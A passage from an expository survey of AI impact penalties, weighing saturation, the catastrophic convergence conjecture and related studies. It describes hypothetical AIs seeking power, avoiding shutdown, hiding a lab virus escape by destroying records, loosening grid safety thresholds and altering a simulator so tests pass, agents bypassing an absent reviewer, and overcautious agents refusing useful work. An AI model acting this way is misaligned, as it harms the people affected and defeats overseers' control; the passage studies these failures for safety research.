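A case with two plans shows why the factor matters. Suppose the useful plan has a score of u and an impact of I, the catastrophic plan has a score of 1 and an impact of C, and doing nothing has a score and an impact of 0. The agent prefers the useful plan to doing nothing when λ is below u/I, and prefers the catastrophic plan to the useful one when λ is below (1 − u)/(C − I). A safe range for λ exists between these two values only if C/I is greater than 1/u. If the useful plan has a score of 0.5, for example, the catastrophic plan must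 have more than twice its impact for a safe range to exist.

Saturation can push the ratio below this limit. Suppose both plans take twenty steps, and each step has a scaled penalty of 1 because it moves the auxiliary goals one step nearer or farther away. The catastrophic plan also destroys something that all these goals require. The table uses the cost-of-inaction scale with γ = 0.996 and a score of 0.5 for the useful plan, and omits the slight discounting of later penalties.

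| Time to repair the damage | Impact of useful plan | Impact of catastrophic plan | Ratio | First plan adopted as λ falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 270 | 13.5 | Useful, at λ = 0.025 |
| 250 steps | 20 | 178 | 8.9 | Useful, at λ = 0.025 |
| 10 steps | 20 | 29.8 | 1.5 | Catastrophic, at λ = 0.034 |
| 1 step | 20 | 21 | 1.05 | Catastrophic, at λ = 0.048 |

If the damage is permanent, the designer can lower λ from 0.025 to 0.002 before the agent switches to the catastrophic plan, but if the agent can repair the damage in ten steps or fewer, the first plan it carries out is the catastrophic one, however slowly the designer lowers λ. Returning to the old scale would not help, because it divides both impacts by 250 and leaves their ratio unchanged. A catastrophic plan that took only ten steps, with damage the agent could repair in one, would have an impact of 11, just over half the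 useful plan's.

Equation 5 has a similar difficulty for a different reason. Since most actions incur a penalty of at most about λ, the penalty for a plan depends largely on how many steps it takes. A useful plan of twenty steps, each gaining half as much future value as the best available action, would incur about 10λ in total. A takeover would have to take about a hundred steps to incur ten times as much, unless it involved giving up reward along the way. A superintelligence that could take over in five steps would incur only about 5λ. Once in control, it could collect its reward at every step without further penalty, because collecting reward does not make it more powerful.

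A more recent design uses an impact penalty but doesn't rely on observing the agent to tune λ. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Aran Nayebi describes an agent meant to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and switch it off. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms.

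The weight of the impact term must exceed 2B/c times the weight of the task. B is the largest possible size of the task reward, so the task can never favor one action over another by more than 2B, and c is the size of impact penalty that has to outweigh such a difference. Nayebi's penalty is an average over the auxiliary goals and always lies between 0 and 1. If there are thirty goals and an action completely ruins one of them, the penalty is 1/30, so with B = 1 the impact term needs more than 60 times the weight of the task. Nayebi proved that in a game with a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits for human approval and keeps its impact penalty at zero.

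This penalty can register damage that a capable agent could easily repair. Although Nayebi describes it as an extension of AUP, it compares the expected auxiliary rewards right after the action with those after inaction, rather than the rewards the agent could attain later. One auxiliary reward is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Breaking the switch reduces this reward from 1 to 0 even if the agent could mend the switch a moment later. To protect a vase in the same way, the designer would have to include an auxiliary reward that depends on the vase.

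## A virus that escapes from the laboratory

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who had led the work on relative reachability, described a case in which the own-reward penalty would fail badly. A general AI works in a synthetic biology laboratory, where it earns reward by designing new viruses. It accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic that kills most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic does not improve the AI's ability to earn reward, the AI receives no penalty for causing it. The AI would, however, be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that does improve its ability to earn reward.

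Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI can attain 0.65 of its goal if it reads a textbook now and 0.60 if it misses the chance. Equation 2, the first own-reward version of the formula, divides the gain of 0.05 by 0.60, which gives a penalty of 0.083λ. Equation 5 divides the gain by what the AI loses by doing nothing, so the penalty is about λ if reading is the AI's best action and earns nothing immediately. Neither equation penalizes a pandemic that leaves the AI's attainable utility at 0.60.

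Suppose the pandemic also cuts off the laboratory's electricity, so that the AI can attain only 0.20. Equation 2 gives a penalty of 0.67λ, but equation 5 still gives zero because it ignores losses. Turner relied on the agent's own reasons to avoid such losses, but those reasons protect people only if the AI needs people for its task.

### Two explanations for the missing penalty

The own-reward penalty for the pandemic is zero because the AI's reward for designing viruses does not depend on whether anyone is alive. The deaths therefore leave its attainable utility unchanged. Saturation is not the cause, since the AI in the example can attain only 0.60 of its goal, and the penalty would still be zero if it could attain 0.05.

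With random auxiliary goals, the deaths add to the penalty only to the extent that the AI's own abilities depend on living people. Suppose the AI relies on people to supply its electricity and repair its equipment, and that its average attainable utility would fall from 0.50 to 0.05 without them. That change of 0.45 is large, so the AI would probably take great care with its viruses. A more capable AI might have robots that could take over all this work within ten steps. If γ is 0.996, the pandemic would then reduce its attainable utility by at most 3.9% for any goal that robots can serve as well as people can. If robots already do the work, the loss is close to zero. The deaths would still reduce attainable utility for goals that require living people, but a random draw may include very few of them.

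People can also hinder an AI, so Krakovna's example needs the condition that the AI gains nothing from the pandemic. If people were about to switch the AI off, their deaths would let it keep earning reward, and even the own-reward penalty would include that gain. Under equation 5, if releasing the virus were the AI's best action, the penalty would be about λ, the same as for reading the textbook. With auxiliary goals, gains and losses can cancel. If the AI loses 0.10 of its attainable utility for some goal because its suppliers have died, and gains 0.10 because nobody is left to switch it off, the penalty for that goal is zero.

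Delayed damage causes another problem, as it did with the open front door. If the AI takes a virus out of the freezer and moves on to another job, doing nothing from then on leads to an outbreak. Preventing the outbreak would count as a change, so a penalty on all changes would discourage the AI from putting the virus back. A comparison that ran until the outbreak would at least penalize the AI for leaving the virus out in the first place.

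In an interview on AXRP (2021), Krakovna said she had once thought it best to make a new comparison with inaction at every step, but the door example had changed her mind. She now leaned toward comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted. She wasn't satisfied with this option either, because such a world becomes steadily less relevant for an agent that works continuously.

### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

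Turner penalized only gains in the agent's ability to do its own task because he believed that catastrophes come mainly from agents seeking power. He stated this idea in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, written under his forum name, TurnTrout (2020): "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

In this conjecture, a catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. An objective catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, does this to many agents with different goals. A goal is aligned if an agent that cares enough about the future would do what people want under every optimal way of pursuing that goal. The conjecture concerns a single capable AI in the real world or a similarly complex setting with other agents, so an optimal player of tic-tac-toe is not a counterexample.

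The argument has two parts. First, as long as people control the future, they can expect to do reasonably well in the long run. Human values may be complicated, but with enough energy, time and skill, people can recover from most setbacks. Second, an AI would realistically take control from people only to serve its own goal. It need not be hostile to do this, because most goals require resources and two agents cannot both have the same ones. For example, two agents with identical rewards for drinking coffee will compete for the coffee.

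Turner recognized exceptions to the conjecture. A goal best achieved by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an agent that values hurting people could cause a catastrophe for its own sake. He also mentioned that an AI might mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war. He did not think this refuted the conjecture, because it concerns the incentives that usually make catastrophic plans optimal.

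He inferred from the conjecture that an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe. If so, designers could prevent catastrophes without describing human values. They could tell an AI to make paperclips or paint a car pink, and penalize it for becoming more powerful.

Joe Collman, a commenter on the post, pointed out that the inference does not follow from the wording. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but even with oxygen they would tend to die from other conditions there. Collman suggested rewording the conjecture to match what Turner meant, which was that if a goal is not evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. He worried that readers would accept the weaker statement and then draw conclusions that need the stronger one.

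Krakovna's virus example is compatible with the weaker statement, because most unaligned goals might lead to catastrophe through power-seeking even if this AI's goal causes one in another way. But we need the stronger statement to conclude that an agent that gains no power is safe, and the example contradicts that statement if an optimal policy can include letting the virus escape.

An optimal agent will take risks with things it doesn't value. If checking the seals on a container takes an hour and contributes nothing to the design of viruses, the best policy for this goal is to skip the check. Rohin Shah, the researcher who had proposed the constant penalty, liked the conjecture partly because he thought the first aim should be to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, without trying to guarantee that they make no mistakes. Here the AI isn't trying to kill anyone, but it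 may know exactly how likely an escape is, so skipping the check isn't a mistake like the mismanagement of the power grid.

Another reader of Turner's posts described a smaller case. An AI is meant to keep someone healthy, but its designers have written the goal so that it scores highest when the person is dead and can no longer fall ill. Killing the person would give the AI no power and would probably lead people to shut it down. Turner agreed that the AI might do this, but said it would not be a catastrophe in his sense, which was closer to an existential threat. That reply does not work for the virus, because the pandemic kills nearly everybody.

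Krakovna's doubts about the conjecture began with catastrophes that do not involve AI. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change can happen without anyone taking over the world, and she thought the world was fragile enough for a superintelligent AI to trigger one of them fairly easily without taking over. On AXRP she said that many catastrophic outcomes could be regarded as side effects, including an AI turning the Earth into paperclips, which Turner would explain by the AI's desire for power. The two explanations lead to different penalties, and only a penalty on side effects could help in the case of the virus.

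She also said that research on impact measures could do harm by creating a false sense of security. Designers might trust a measure that misses some important case, and so deploy an advanced AI without other safeguards. In the virus laboratory, for instance, people might relax their own containment rules because the AI had a low measured impact.

Theorems about power-seeking do not settle the disagreement. Turner's results, and similar ones by others, are about how often optimal agents would find power useful. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a philosophical critique by Thorstad, raises five challenges to such theorems, including a 2021 model by Turner and colleagues. Even if these challenges fail, the theorems show at most that many goals lead to power-seeking, and Turner's inference also requires that catastrophes seldom happen without it.

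The conjecture that unaligned goals tend toward catastrophe is open to question. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an AI scores well by doing something its designers did not want, have been benign. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns optimal agents and the AIs in those examples were not optimal.

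### The dispute over SafeLife

Krakovna first objected that the own-reward penalty fails to prevent ordinary side effects. The agent's reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want, and if it were accurate, nobody would need an impact measure. Preserving the agent's ability to earn that reward therefore does little to protect anything else. A penalty on random auxiliary goals can prevent side effects by penalizing losses, but she argued that an own-reward penalty could not do so even in principle.

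Krakovna expected the own-reward penalty to perform poorly on SafeLife, where Turner and colleagues had reduced side effects with a single random auxiliary goal. Turner had reported those results in the same series of posts that ended by recommending the own-reward penalty. She thought this could mislead readers into believing that the recommended method had passed the same tests, and noted that Turner had tried it only on the off-switch level.

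Turner agreed that it would perform poorly on SafeLife, but said that the conjecture did not apply there. A SafeLife level contains no other agents for the AI to gain power over. A person can affect the level only through the AI, so the AI should preserve the person's abilities by preserving its own. In the real world, people can act for themselves unless something takes away that power. Turner admitted that the boundary between the two kinds of environment was hard to locate.

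Krakovna disagreed. She wrote that if she cared only about the green patterns and could not create new ones, it would be "cold comfort" that the agent was not seeking power while it destroyed them all. She would lose her ability to get what she wanted, which seemed to her a catastrophe. By Turner's definition, it would be a catastrophe for her but not an objective one.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Turner and his co-authors tried the task reward as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife. The agent earned about as much reward as PPO, the agent without a penalty, and caused about as many side effects. They explained that changes in the agent's attainable utility for the task did not correlate with side effects. This result confirms what both sides had predicted, but it does not test the conjecture, since nobody in SafeLife has any power to lose. The virus example is harder to set aside because it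 takes place in the real world, among people who could otherwise act for themselves.

Krakovna also suspected that the own-reward penalty would set the task and the penalty against each other. At a high penalty weight the agent would do nothing, and at a low one it would maximize its reward. She proposed a test in which an agent can do nothing, put a strawberry on a plate, or take over the world and then put the strawberry on a plate. The own-reward agent would be useful only if, at some penalty weight, it put the strawberry on the plate without taking over, instead of switching directly from doing nothing to taking over as the weight fell.

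### Would a capable agent be careful anyway?

Turner answered that he was trying to solve a different problem, which was how to prevent an agent from seeking power. He thought this might be the main way a superintelligence would have a large impact. Designers who could not prevent power-seeking alone could not prevent both it and smaller side effects, so he wanted to deal with power-seeking first. He did not think random auxiliary goals were a reliable way to do this, because an agent could build a device that holds its attainable utilities constant while it gains power. He acknowledged that Shah and others had given good arguments against his equations, and that random goals or a different baseline might still help.

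He also thought ordinary side effects would matter less as agents became smarter. A smart enough agent would realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it.

A calculation shows when this would work for the virus. Suppose each time step is an hour, γ is 0.996, and the AI earns its reward at a steady rate. Checking the seals takes one hour and so reduces what the AI can expect to earn by 0.4%. If people would switch it off immediately after an escape, the AI would skip the check only if the chance of an escape were below 0.4%. If they needed n hours to trace the outbreak to the laboratory, the AI would still earn its reward during that time, and being switched off would cost it only a fraction γⁿ of the total. It would then skip the check if

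p · γⁿ < 1 − γ

where p is the chance of an escape without the check. With a 1% chance, the AI skips the check if tracing takes longer than about ten days. Even if the virus were certain to escape, the AI would skip the check if tracing took longer than about eight weeks.

A more patient AI would be more careful. At γ = 0.9999, a 1% chance of an escape would make it check the seals unless people would take more than about five years to trace the escape. Greater patience shrinks the relative loss that AUP can measure, but it makes the threat of being switched off a stronger deterrent. This partly supports Turner's reply, at least for damage that people will notice and trace to a patient agent.

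If the outbreak looks natural and nobody ever suspects the laboratory, the threat of shutdown gives the AI no reason to be careful. The threat may also encourage the AI to hide the escape. If destroying the laboratory's records takes no longer than checking the seals and is just as effective at keeping the AI switched on, the AI has no reason to prefer checking the seals.

The reply also fails if the damage comes too fast for people to respond. A virus might spread around the world before the first patients have symptoms, and then kill the people who would have investigated. Turner's condition was that people still have power over the agent. He expected them to lose that power to an agent that sought it, but a pandemic would remove it just as completely, even though the AI had never sought it.

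### An agent that foresees everything

In the series of posts that included the conjecture, Turner defined impact as a change in how well an agent expects to be able to achieve its goal. Shah raised the more general problem that an agent with perfect foresight never experiences such a change. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, an optimal agent knows from the start everything that will happen under its plan. If the plan includes reading textbooks or seizing a factory, the agent has already counted the benefits.

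In symbols, let V(s₀) be the optimal value of the agent's starting state, and let r₀, r₁ and so on be the rewards it earns by following its optimal plan. After t steps it is in a state sₜ, and

V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ)

The right-hand side is the same for every t. Suppose the only reward is 1 point, ten steps away, and γ is 0.996. At the start, the optimal value is 0.961. It rises toward 1 as the reward gets closer, but only because there is less time left to discount. Discounted back to the start, it is always 0.961, even if the agent takes over the world on step five.

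The argument only partly applies to auxiliary goals, because the agent is not following the best plan for them. If it burns all the red dye in the laboratory, its attainable utility for making red cubes falls, even though it foresaw the fire. Shah therefore thought auxiliary goals were a good proxy for power, except in very strange circumstances or when a clever agent was trying to exploit them. He did not consider them safe for a superintelligence.

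For an auxiliary goal, the equals sign in the formula becomes "greater than or equal to", because the agent's actual plan cannot do better than the best plan for that goal. In a deterministic world, an agent with perfect foresight can therefore lose attainable utility compared with its earlier expectations but never gain it. The starting value already includes whatever the agent could achieve by seizing power. Gains appear only when the formula compares an action with something worse than the best plan, such as doing nothing.

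Turner's equations make that comparison, so their penalties do not vanish. Shah described this as measuring the agent's expectations against "dumber" beliefs, meaning what it would expect if it first did nothing, or acted at random, for a number of steps. He objected that the comparison does not use the AI's understanding of the world, and that its effect would depend heavily on the environment.

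Without auxiliary goals, this comparison is the only protection left. Shah thought the own-reward penalty then amounted to telling an agent to maximize its reward but not its long-term reward, and that this had little to do with power. He would have preferred a simpler method with a similar effect, either *satisficing* (accepting any plan that is good enough) or *quantilization* (choosing at random from the best few percent of possible actions).

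Turner tried to explain his distinction using the example of a factory. An owner tells the manager to make many paperclips this month, but threatens to fire the manager for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this is clear only because the owner has listed what the manager may not do. He did not know whether repairing a broken machine, making the staff work longer hours, or buying better steel to reduce defects would count as increasing capacity. He also could not see what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and did not claim to have answers yet.

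He replied to the argument about foresight that he meant power as people intuitively perceive it, which is the set of opportunities that an agent of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. By this standard, an AI that acquires a lot of money becomes more powerful, even if it knew from the start that it would get it.

Shah objected that if designers may rely on human intuition, they have plenty of other solutions, such as telling the AI to be nice or to do what people mean. Those solutions require the AI to know something about people, but so does penalizing power as people perceive it. He granted that power might be easier than niceness to define without reference to people, but said his argument about optimal agents would apply again to any such definition. After further private discussion, Turner explained that he was defending only the concept of penalizing power, and that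 the concept being correct should make people only slightly more optimistic about implementing it for a superintelligence.

The intuitive definition does not cover the virus's escape either. A person watching the laboratory would not say the AI had become more powerful when the virus escaped, unless the AI stood to gain from the deaths.

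## Measuring damage from a standpoint other than the agent's

The people who die in the pandemic can no longer achieve anything, even if the AI can still achieve as much as before. A penalty based on what people can achieve would therefore be close to its maximum in the virus example, however capable the AI is.

Measuring from the owner's standpoint also captures the damage of breaking the vase. Suppose the discount factor γ is again 0.996, and the robot can replace the vase in one step while the owner would need 250. By breaking the vase, the robot loses at most 0.4% of its attainable utility, but the owner loses up to 63%. The owner's loss does not change if the robot becomes more capable.

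This is enough to make the parcel robot go around the vase. In that example γ was 0.99 and λ was 0.1, and before any penalty the straight route was worth 0.961 and the detour 0.941. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to have the vase on the dining table, and the owner could put it there in eight steps. Her attainable utility is 0.923 while the vase is whole and about 0.075 if she must first spend 250 steps replacing it. The penalty for breaking it is therefore about 0.085, which reduces the value of the straight route to about 0.88. The detour is still worth 0.941, because taking it doesn't change what the owner can do with the vase. This avoids the problem with a penalty based on the robot's own abilities, which could be as large for a step in the wrong direction as for the damage.

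However, the owner might tell the robot to replace the vase. If the calculation includes the robot's help, repairing the damage takes her little longer than asking, and the penalty is again tiny. A tiny penalty would be fair if the robot obeyed, but the penalty is supposed to protect her when it doesn't. The designer therefore has to calculate what people could do without the AI.

### An agent that returns the key

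Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, gave agents a reward that depends on what others can achieve. In their basic model, one agent finishes its task and other agents then use the world it leaves behind. The designer supplies a set of value functions, each giving the total reward that another agent could expect from a given state. The designer also assigns each function V a probability P(V), because the first agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. When the first agent finishes in a state s′, it receives a bonus of

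γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

in addition to its own reward, which is multiplied by α₁. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is zero, it ignores its own reward. Unlike AUP, this method lets the value functions describe agents with quite different abilities from the one that is learning, including agents that act far from optimally.

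The researchers tested the method in a grid where agents collect wood and a hammer and make a box in a locked factory, which has only one key. When α₂ was zero, the first agent walked out with the key, which made the second agent's task impossible. With a positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out. At higher values, it also carried extra materials to the factory and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter.

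In another version, both agents worked at the same time and the second followed a fixed routine. The first agent's own reward had a weight of 1.

| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key when α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, so the first loses 8 points and the second gains 8.

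A penalty on the first agent's own abilities could instead encourage it to keep the key, because with the key it can still get into the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not vary how capable the first agent was. But if the first agent could make a new key in one step, the second agent would still lose 90 points when the first walked out with the old one.

The method depends on having good value functions, and the researchers did not try to obtain realistic ones. They suggested that designers might get them by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. They also noted that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the caring coefficients hard to choose. An agent might also put off finishing its task to avoid a bad final assessment, but the researchers proved that it will always finish if it loses some reward at every step, rewards are not discounted,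 and some policy is certain to reach an end state.

Saturation could return if the agent used a shortcut to estimate others' value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm, empathetic Q-learning, which estimates another agent's value from the reward the first agent would get if the two swapped positions. A very capable robot that imagined itself in its owner's position, but with its own skills, would conclude that she could replace the vase in one step.

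### Could such an agent help anyone?

Shah objected to this approach in 2018. Turner's post had mentioned that impact might be defined by the utilities humanity can attain, and Shah replied that an AI penalized for changing these would never help people do anything. For example, teaching the owner to make pottery would incur a penalty because it changes what she can achieve.

Turner answered that Shah might be overlooking how the threat of being switched off gives the AI an incentive to seek people's approval. Shah agreed that this helped, but he thought it left out a lot of what people would want. If an asteroid were about to wipe out humanity, the AI could not stop it, even though it would know that people wanted it to.

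Penalizing only losses answers the simplest form of the objection. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried this by replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the first agent's starting state. The agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but gets no bonus for leaving them better off. It would then incur no penalty for giving the pottery lessons, but would have no reason to give them unless they were part of its task.

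AUP penalizes gains partly to keep an agent from avoiding shutdown. From people's standpoint, the agent's avoiding shutdown is a loss, because they can no longer stop it from interfering with their goals. A penalty on people's losses could therefore discourage this, as long as the value functions include goals the agent might interfere with.

A harder problem is that many useful actions make something more difficult for somebody. In one of the paper's examples, several agents start from different places and want to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it for the next. If the first agent is rewarded for the average result, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. If it is rewarded for the worst result, it moves the doll closer to whoever is farthest away. If only losses count, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would put one agent at a disadvantage.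 A similar penalty might lead an AI to refuse to build a hospital because the building would spoil a neighbor's view.

A smaller α₂ would permit some losses, but the designer would then have to decide how much each person's loss should count. In another example, an agent's shortest route to an exit goes through a gardener's garden. The agent takes that route when the weight on the gardener is 0 and goes around when the weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 points building a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too.

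Comparing with the starting state can also penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. An assistant that looks after somebody for twenty years would incur a penalty as that person aged. Comparing with inaction would avoid this but bring back the problem of the open front door.

Shah said that a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals sounded to him like a definition of a bad outcome, not of a bad impact. The losses-only version requires the designer to model what people want and can do, which Turner's proxy was meant to avoid.

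### A weaker agent as the gauge

Turner describes power as "easily exploitable opportunities" for an agent of roughly human intelligence, which suggests a simpler measure than a model of humanity. The designer could choose a *reference agent* with fixed, modest abilities and base the penalty on how well that agent could achieve the auxiliary goals. If the reference agent needs 250 steps to replace a vase, it loses up to 63% of its attainable utility when the vase breaks, even if the real agent could replace it in one step. The SafeLife experiments came close to this by accident, because the network that estimated attainable utility stopped learning long before the agent did.

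Shah objects that "dumber" beliefs leave out what the AI understands about the world, and that objection applies here too. In the virus laboratory, a reference agent that knew no biology would not expect a leaking container to cause any harm, so the penalty for the leak would be zero.

People usually hold somebody responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. Krakovna also worried that if an impact measure counted only those effects, the agent might deliberately achieve its results through effects that are hard to predict.

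The designer could avoid part of this problem by making the reference agent less capable than the AI but no less informed. The AI would predict what each action does to the world, and the penalty would depend on what the reference agent could achieve in the predicted world. A leaking container would then raise the penalty, because the AI foresees the outbreak and the reference agent can't undo it. But the designer would have to trust the AI's predictions, and the AI could lower its penalty by distorting them.

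Designers can also easily choose a reference agent that is too weak. Suppose a goal gives a single reward of 1, and the reference agent normally needs k steps to reach it. If damage adds k steps of repairs, the agent's attainable utility drops from γᵏ to γ²ᵏ. At γ = 0.996, this is a drop of 0.004 if k is 1, 0.25 if k is 173, and only 0.018 if k is 1,000. The slowest agent loses little because its attainable utility was only about 0.018 before the damage.

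Dividing by the reference agent's attainable utility corrects for this, but it can also make trivial obstacles count as severe damage. If the agent needs 250 steps to open a door, closing the door could reduce its attainable utility by 63%, the same reduction as in the vase example.

A penalty measured with a fixed reference agent can also miss gains that only a more capable agent could use. If the AI acquires a lot of money, the reference agent could do more in the AI's place, so the penalty reflects the gain. But if the AI discovers a flaw in a bank's software that is too subtle for the reference agent to exploit, the penalty is zero.

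### The bucket of water

A designer could keep the capable agent's own attainable utilities and give more weight to goals that matter to people. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, used a bucket of water to argue that some knowledge of what matters is unavoidable. An AI might kick the bucket over into a swimming pool on its way to do something else. If people just need some liquid, almost anything could replace the water. But if the water is a widow's last reminder of her husband, who had bathed in it, the same spill is irreversible, as any change to the contents would be.

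Armstrong pointed out that almost any action could cause huge and irreparable harm according to some possible set of values, so an AI that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

Krakovna replied that an impact measure has two ways to tell the cases apart. The penalty weight λ expresses how important the task is. If the AI has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer should set λ low enough for it to kick the bucket. Weights on the individual auxiliary goals can express how important the water is.

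She thought an AI could set these weights without detailed instructions from people, because it could infer some preferences from how people have arranged their surroundings. If a household has kept an old bucket of water on a shelf for years, somebody probably values it. In her view, an impact measure may depend on human values as long as it requires less information about them than learning them in full would. Armstrong agreed. He thought people with very different values could still agree on what counts as a low impact, so the AI would need to know only part of what they value.

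Turner thought this was the wrong framing. He said AUP is less concerned with literal reversibility than with whether the agent leaves people enough power to get it to do what they want. This is a good answer for ordinary water, since the household can tell the AI to refill the bucket. But it doesn't help the widow, who cannot get the original water back however obedient the AI is.

Weights that add up to 1 can counter dilution but not saturation, because no weighted average can exceed the largest loss. Weights of any size can offset saturation in some cases. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole. At γ = 0.996, losing the vase permanently lowers attainable utility by 250, while a break that takes one step to repair lowers it by 1. With a weight of 250, the penalty for the repairable break would equal the penalty for the permanent loss at a weight of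 1. The robot could still walk about freely, because its steps don't affect how long the vase stays whole.

But the right weight depends on the repair time, and is about 25 for a robot that needs ten steps. If the designer chose this weight and the robot learned to replace the vase in one step, the penalty would be only a tenth of what the designer intended. If the robot could mend the vase without losing any reward, the penalty would be zero whatever the weight.

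When something is irreplaceable, a more precise goal works better than a heavier weight. A goal of having water in the bucket saturates. Specifying that particular water prevents this, unless the AI can recover it from the pool. The designer or the AI still has to know that this water is special.

### Scoring the harm itself

A penalty could also apply to the damage directly, regardless of what anyone could still achieve. For example, it could apply to a broken vase even if somebody could replace the vase quickly.

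Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried such a penalty on pairs of cooperating language-model agents. The agents worked on separate programming tasks in a shared repository, and one always needed a change to a file the other owned. They were instructed to send such requests to a reviewer, who was unavailable. The file's owner often made the change anyway, which the researchers call a favor. The obvious way to make the change broke software belonging to a third team outside the conversation, although a safe alternative always existed.

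The penalty experiment used one model, GPT-6-Luna, in 20 runs of ten tasks each. Both agents earned 10 points for every test of their own work that passed. In the penalty condition, the prompt also warned that they would lose 10 points for every failed test of an absent team's software, and they received a running record of their losses. The researchers did not retrain the model.

The penalty reduced the share of favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1% and the share of tasks with any favor from 77.5% to 70.5%. These percentages imply that harmful favors in 200 tasks fell from 68 to 34, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. In one task, an agent without the penalty raised a size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service in the repository. With the penalty, the agent added a separate limit for the service that needed it. But in another task, the agent with the penalty withheld a change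 that the agent without it had made harmlessly.

The point deductions may not have been the main cause of the drop. When Choudhury and colleagues gave the agents reports on the broken software without deducting points, the harmful share fell almost as far, to 25.5%. Agents in the penalty condition could also see from the running record that they had done damage, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the information.

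This kind of penalty need not saturate, because the agent loses 10 points for a failed test even if it could repair the software in a moment. But the penalty covers only the harms somebody has specified. Here, the researchers designed the harmful changes and wrote tests to detect them. In an ordinary workplace, the designer would again face the problem of listing everything that could go wrong.

Overman and Bayati used scores from supervising models in place of attainable utilities. Evaluators such as these models can judge cases that nobody listed in advance.

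### How much a fixed objective would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues proved a result about how much a designer must specify to make a capable agent safe. In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a score between −1 and 1. These preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximizes a substitute objective that the designer fixes in advance. The agent is very capable, meaning it knows exactly how its actions affect the world.

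The model compares the agent's performance with two benchmarks. The first is the best result possible for a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average result when a very capable agent pursues an unrelated goal, which is expected to be much worse. A catastrophe is defined as performance below a threshold V† that lies between the two.

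Their first theorem says that to keep the agent at or above this threshold, the substitute objective must contain at least

(1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true preferences. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true score when the agent pursues the best unrelated goal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. To find p, take each outcome and ask how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The largest of these probabilities is p.

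For example, if V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest that real cases would require far more. Describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need to identify millions or billions of safe outcomes, because any particular one will probably be unattainable.

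They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages happen because protective systems shut down equipment, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could fix either fault after discovering it, but there are too many possible faults to rule out in advance.

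The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, since someone who dislikes one broken vase will probably dislike another. A second theorem allows similar outcomes to share a score, but still assumes that the scores of different groups are independent. The bound then depends on the probability that the agent can reach each group.

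A third theorem shows that even if the objective contains very little information, some objective combined with a suitable limit on optimization does better than the best uninformed policy. This requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The limit penalizes the agent for departing from those policies, much as an impact penalty does for departing from inaction.

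These results apply most directly to penalties that score harm. Under the theorem's assumptions, if the designer fixes the scores in advance and a very capable agent maximizes them, the scores must contain an enormous amount of information to be safe. The researchers suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences during deployment could reduce this requirement.

The theorem does not apply directly to AUP. It assumes that the designer chooses the objective knowing nothing about the environment beyond what the true preferences reveal, whereas an AUP penalty depends on what the agent can do in the environment it is in. AUP also compares actions with inaction, so it benefits from the fact that doing nothing is usually tolerable in a world that people have arranged to suit themselves. An objective that scores only outcomes cannot use that fact. The theorem therefore does not rule out a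 successful impact penalty, but it also does not show how to avoid saturation.

### What a reward does to a trained model

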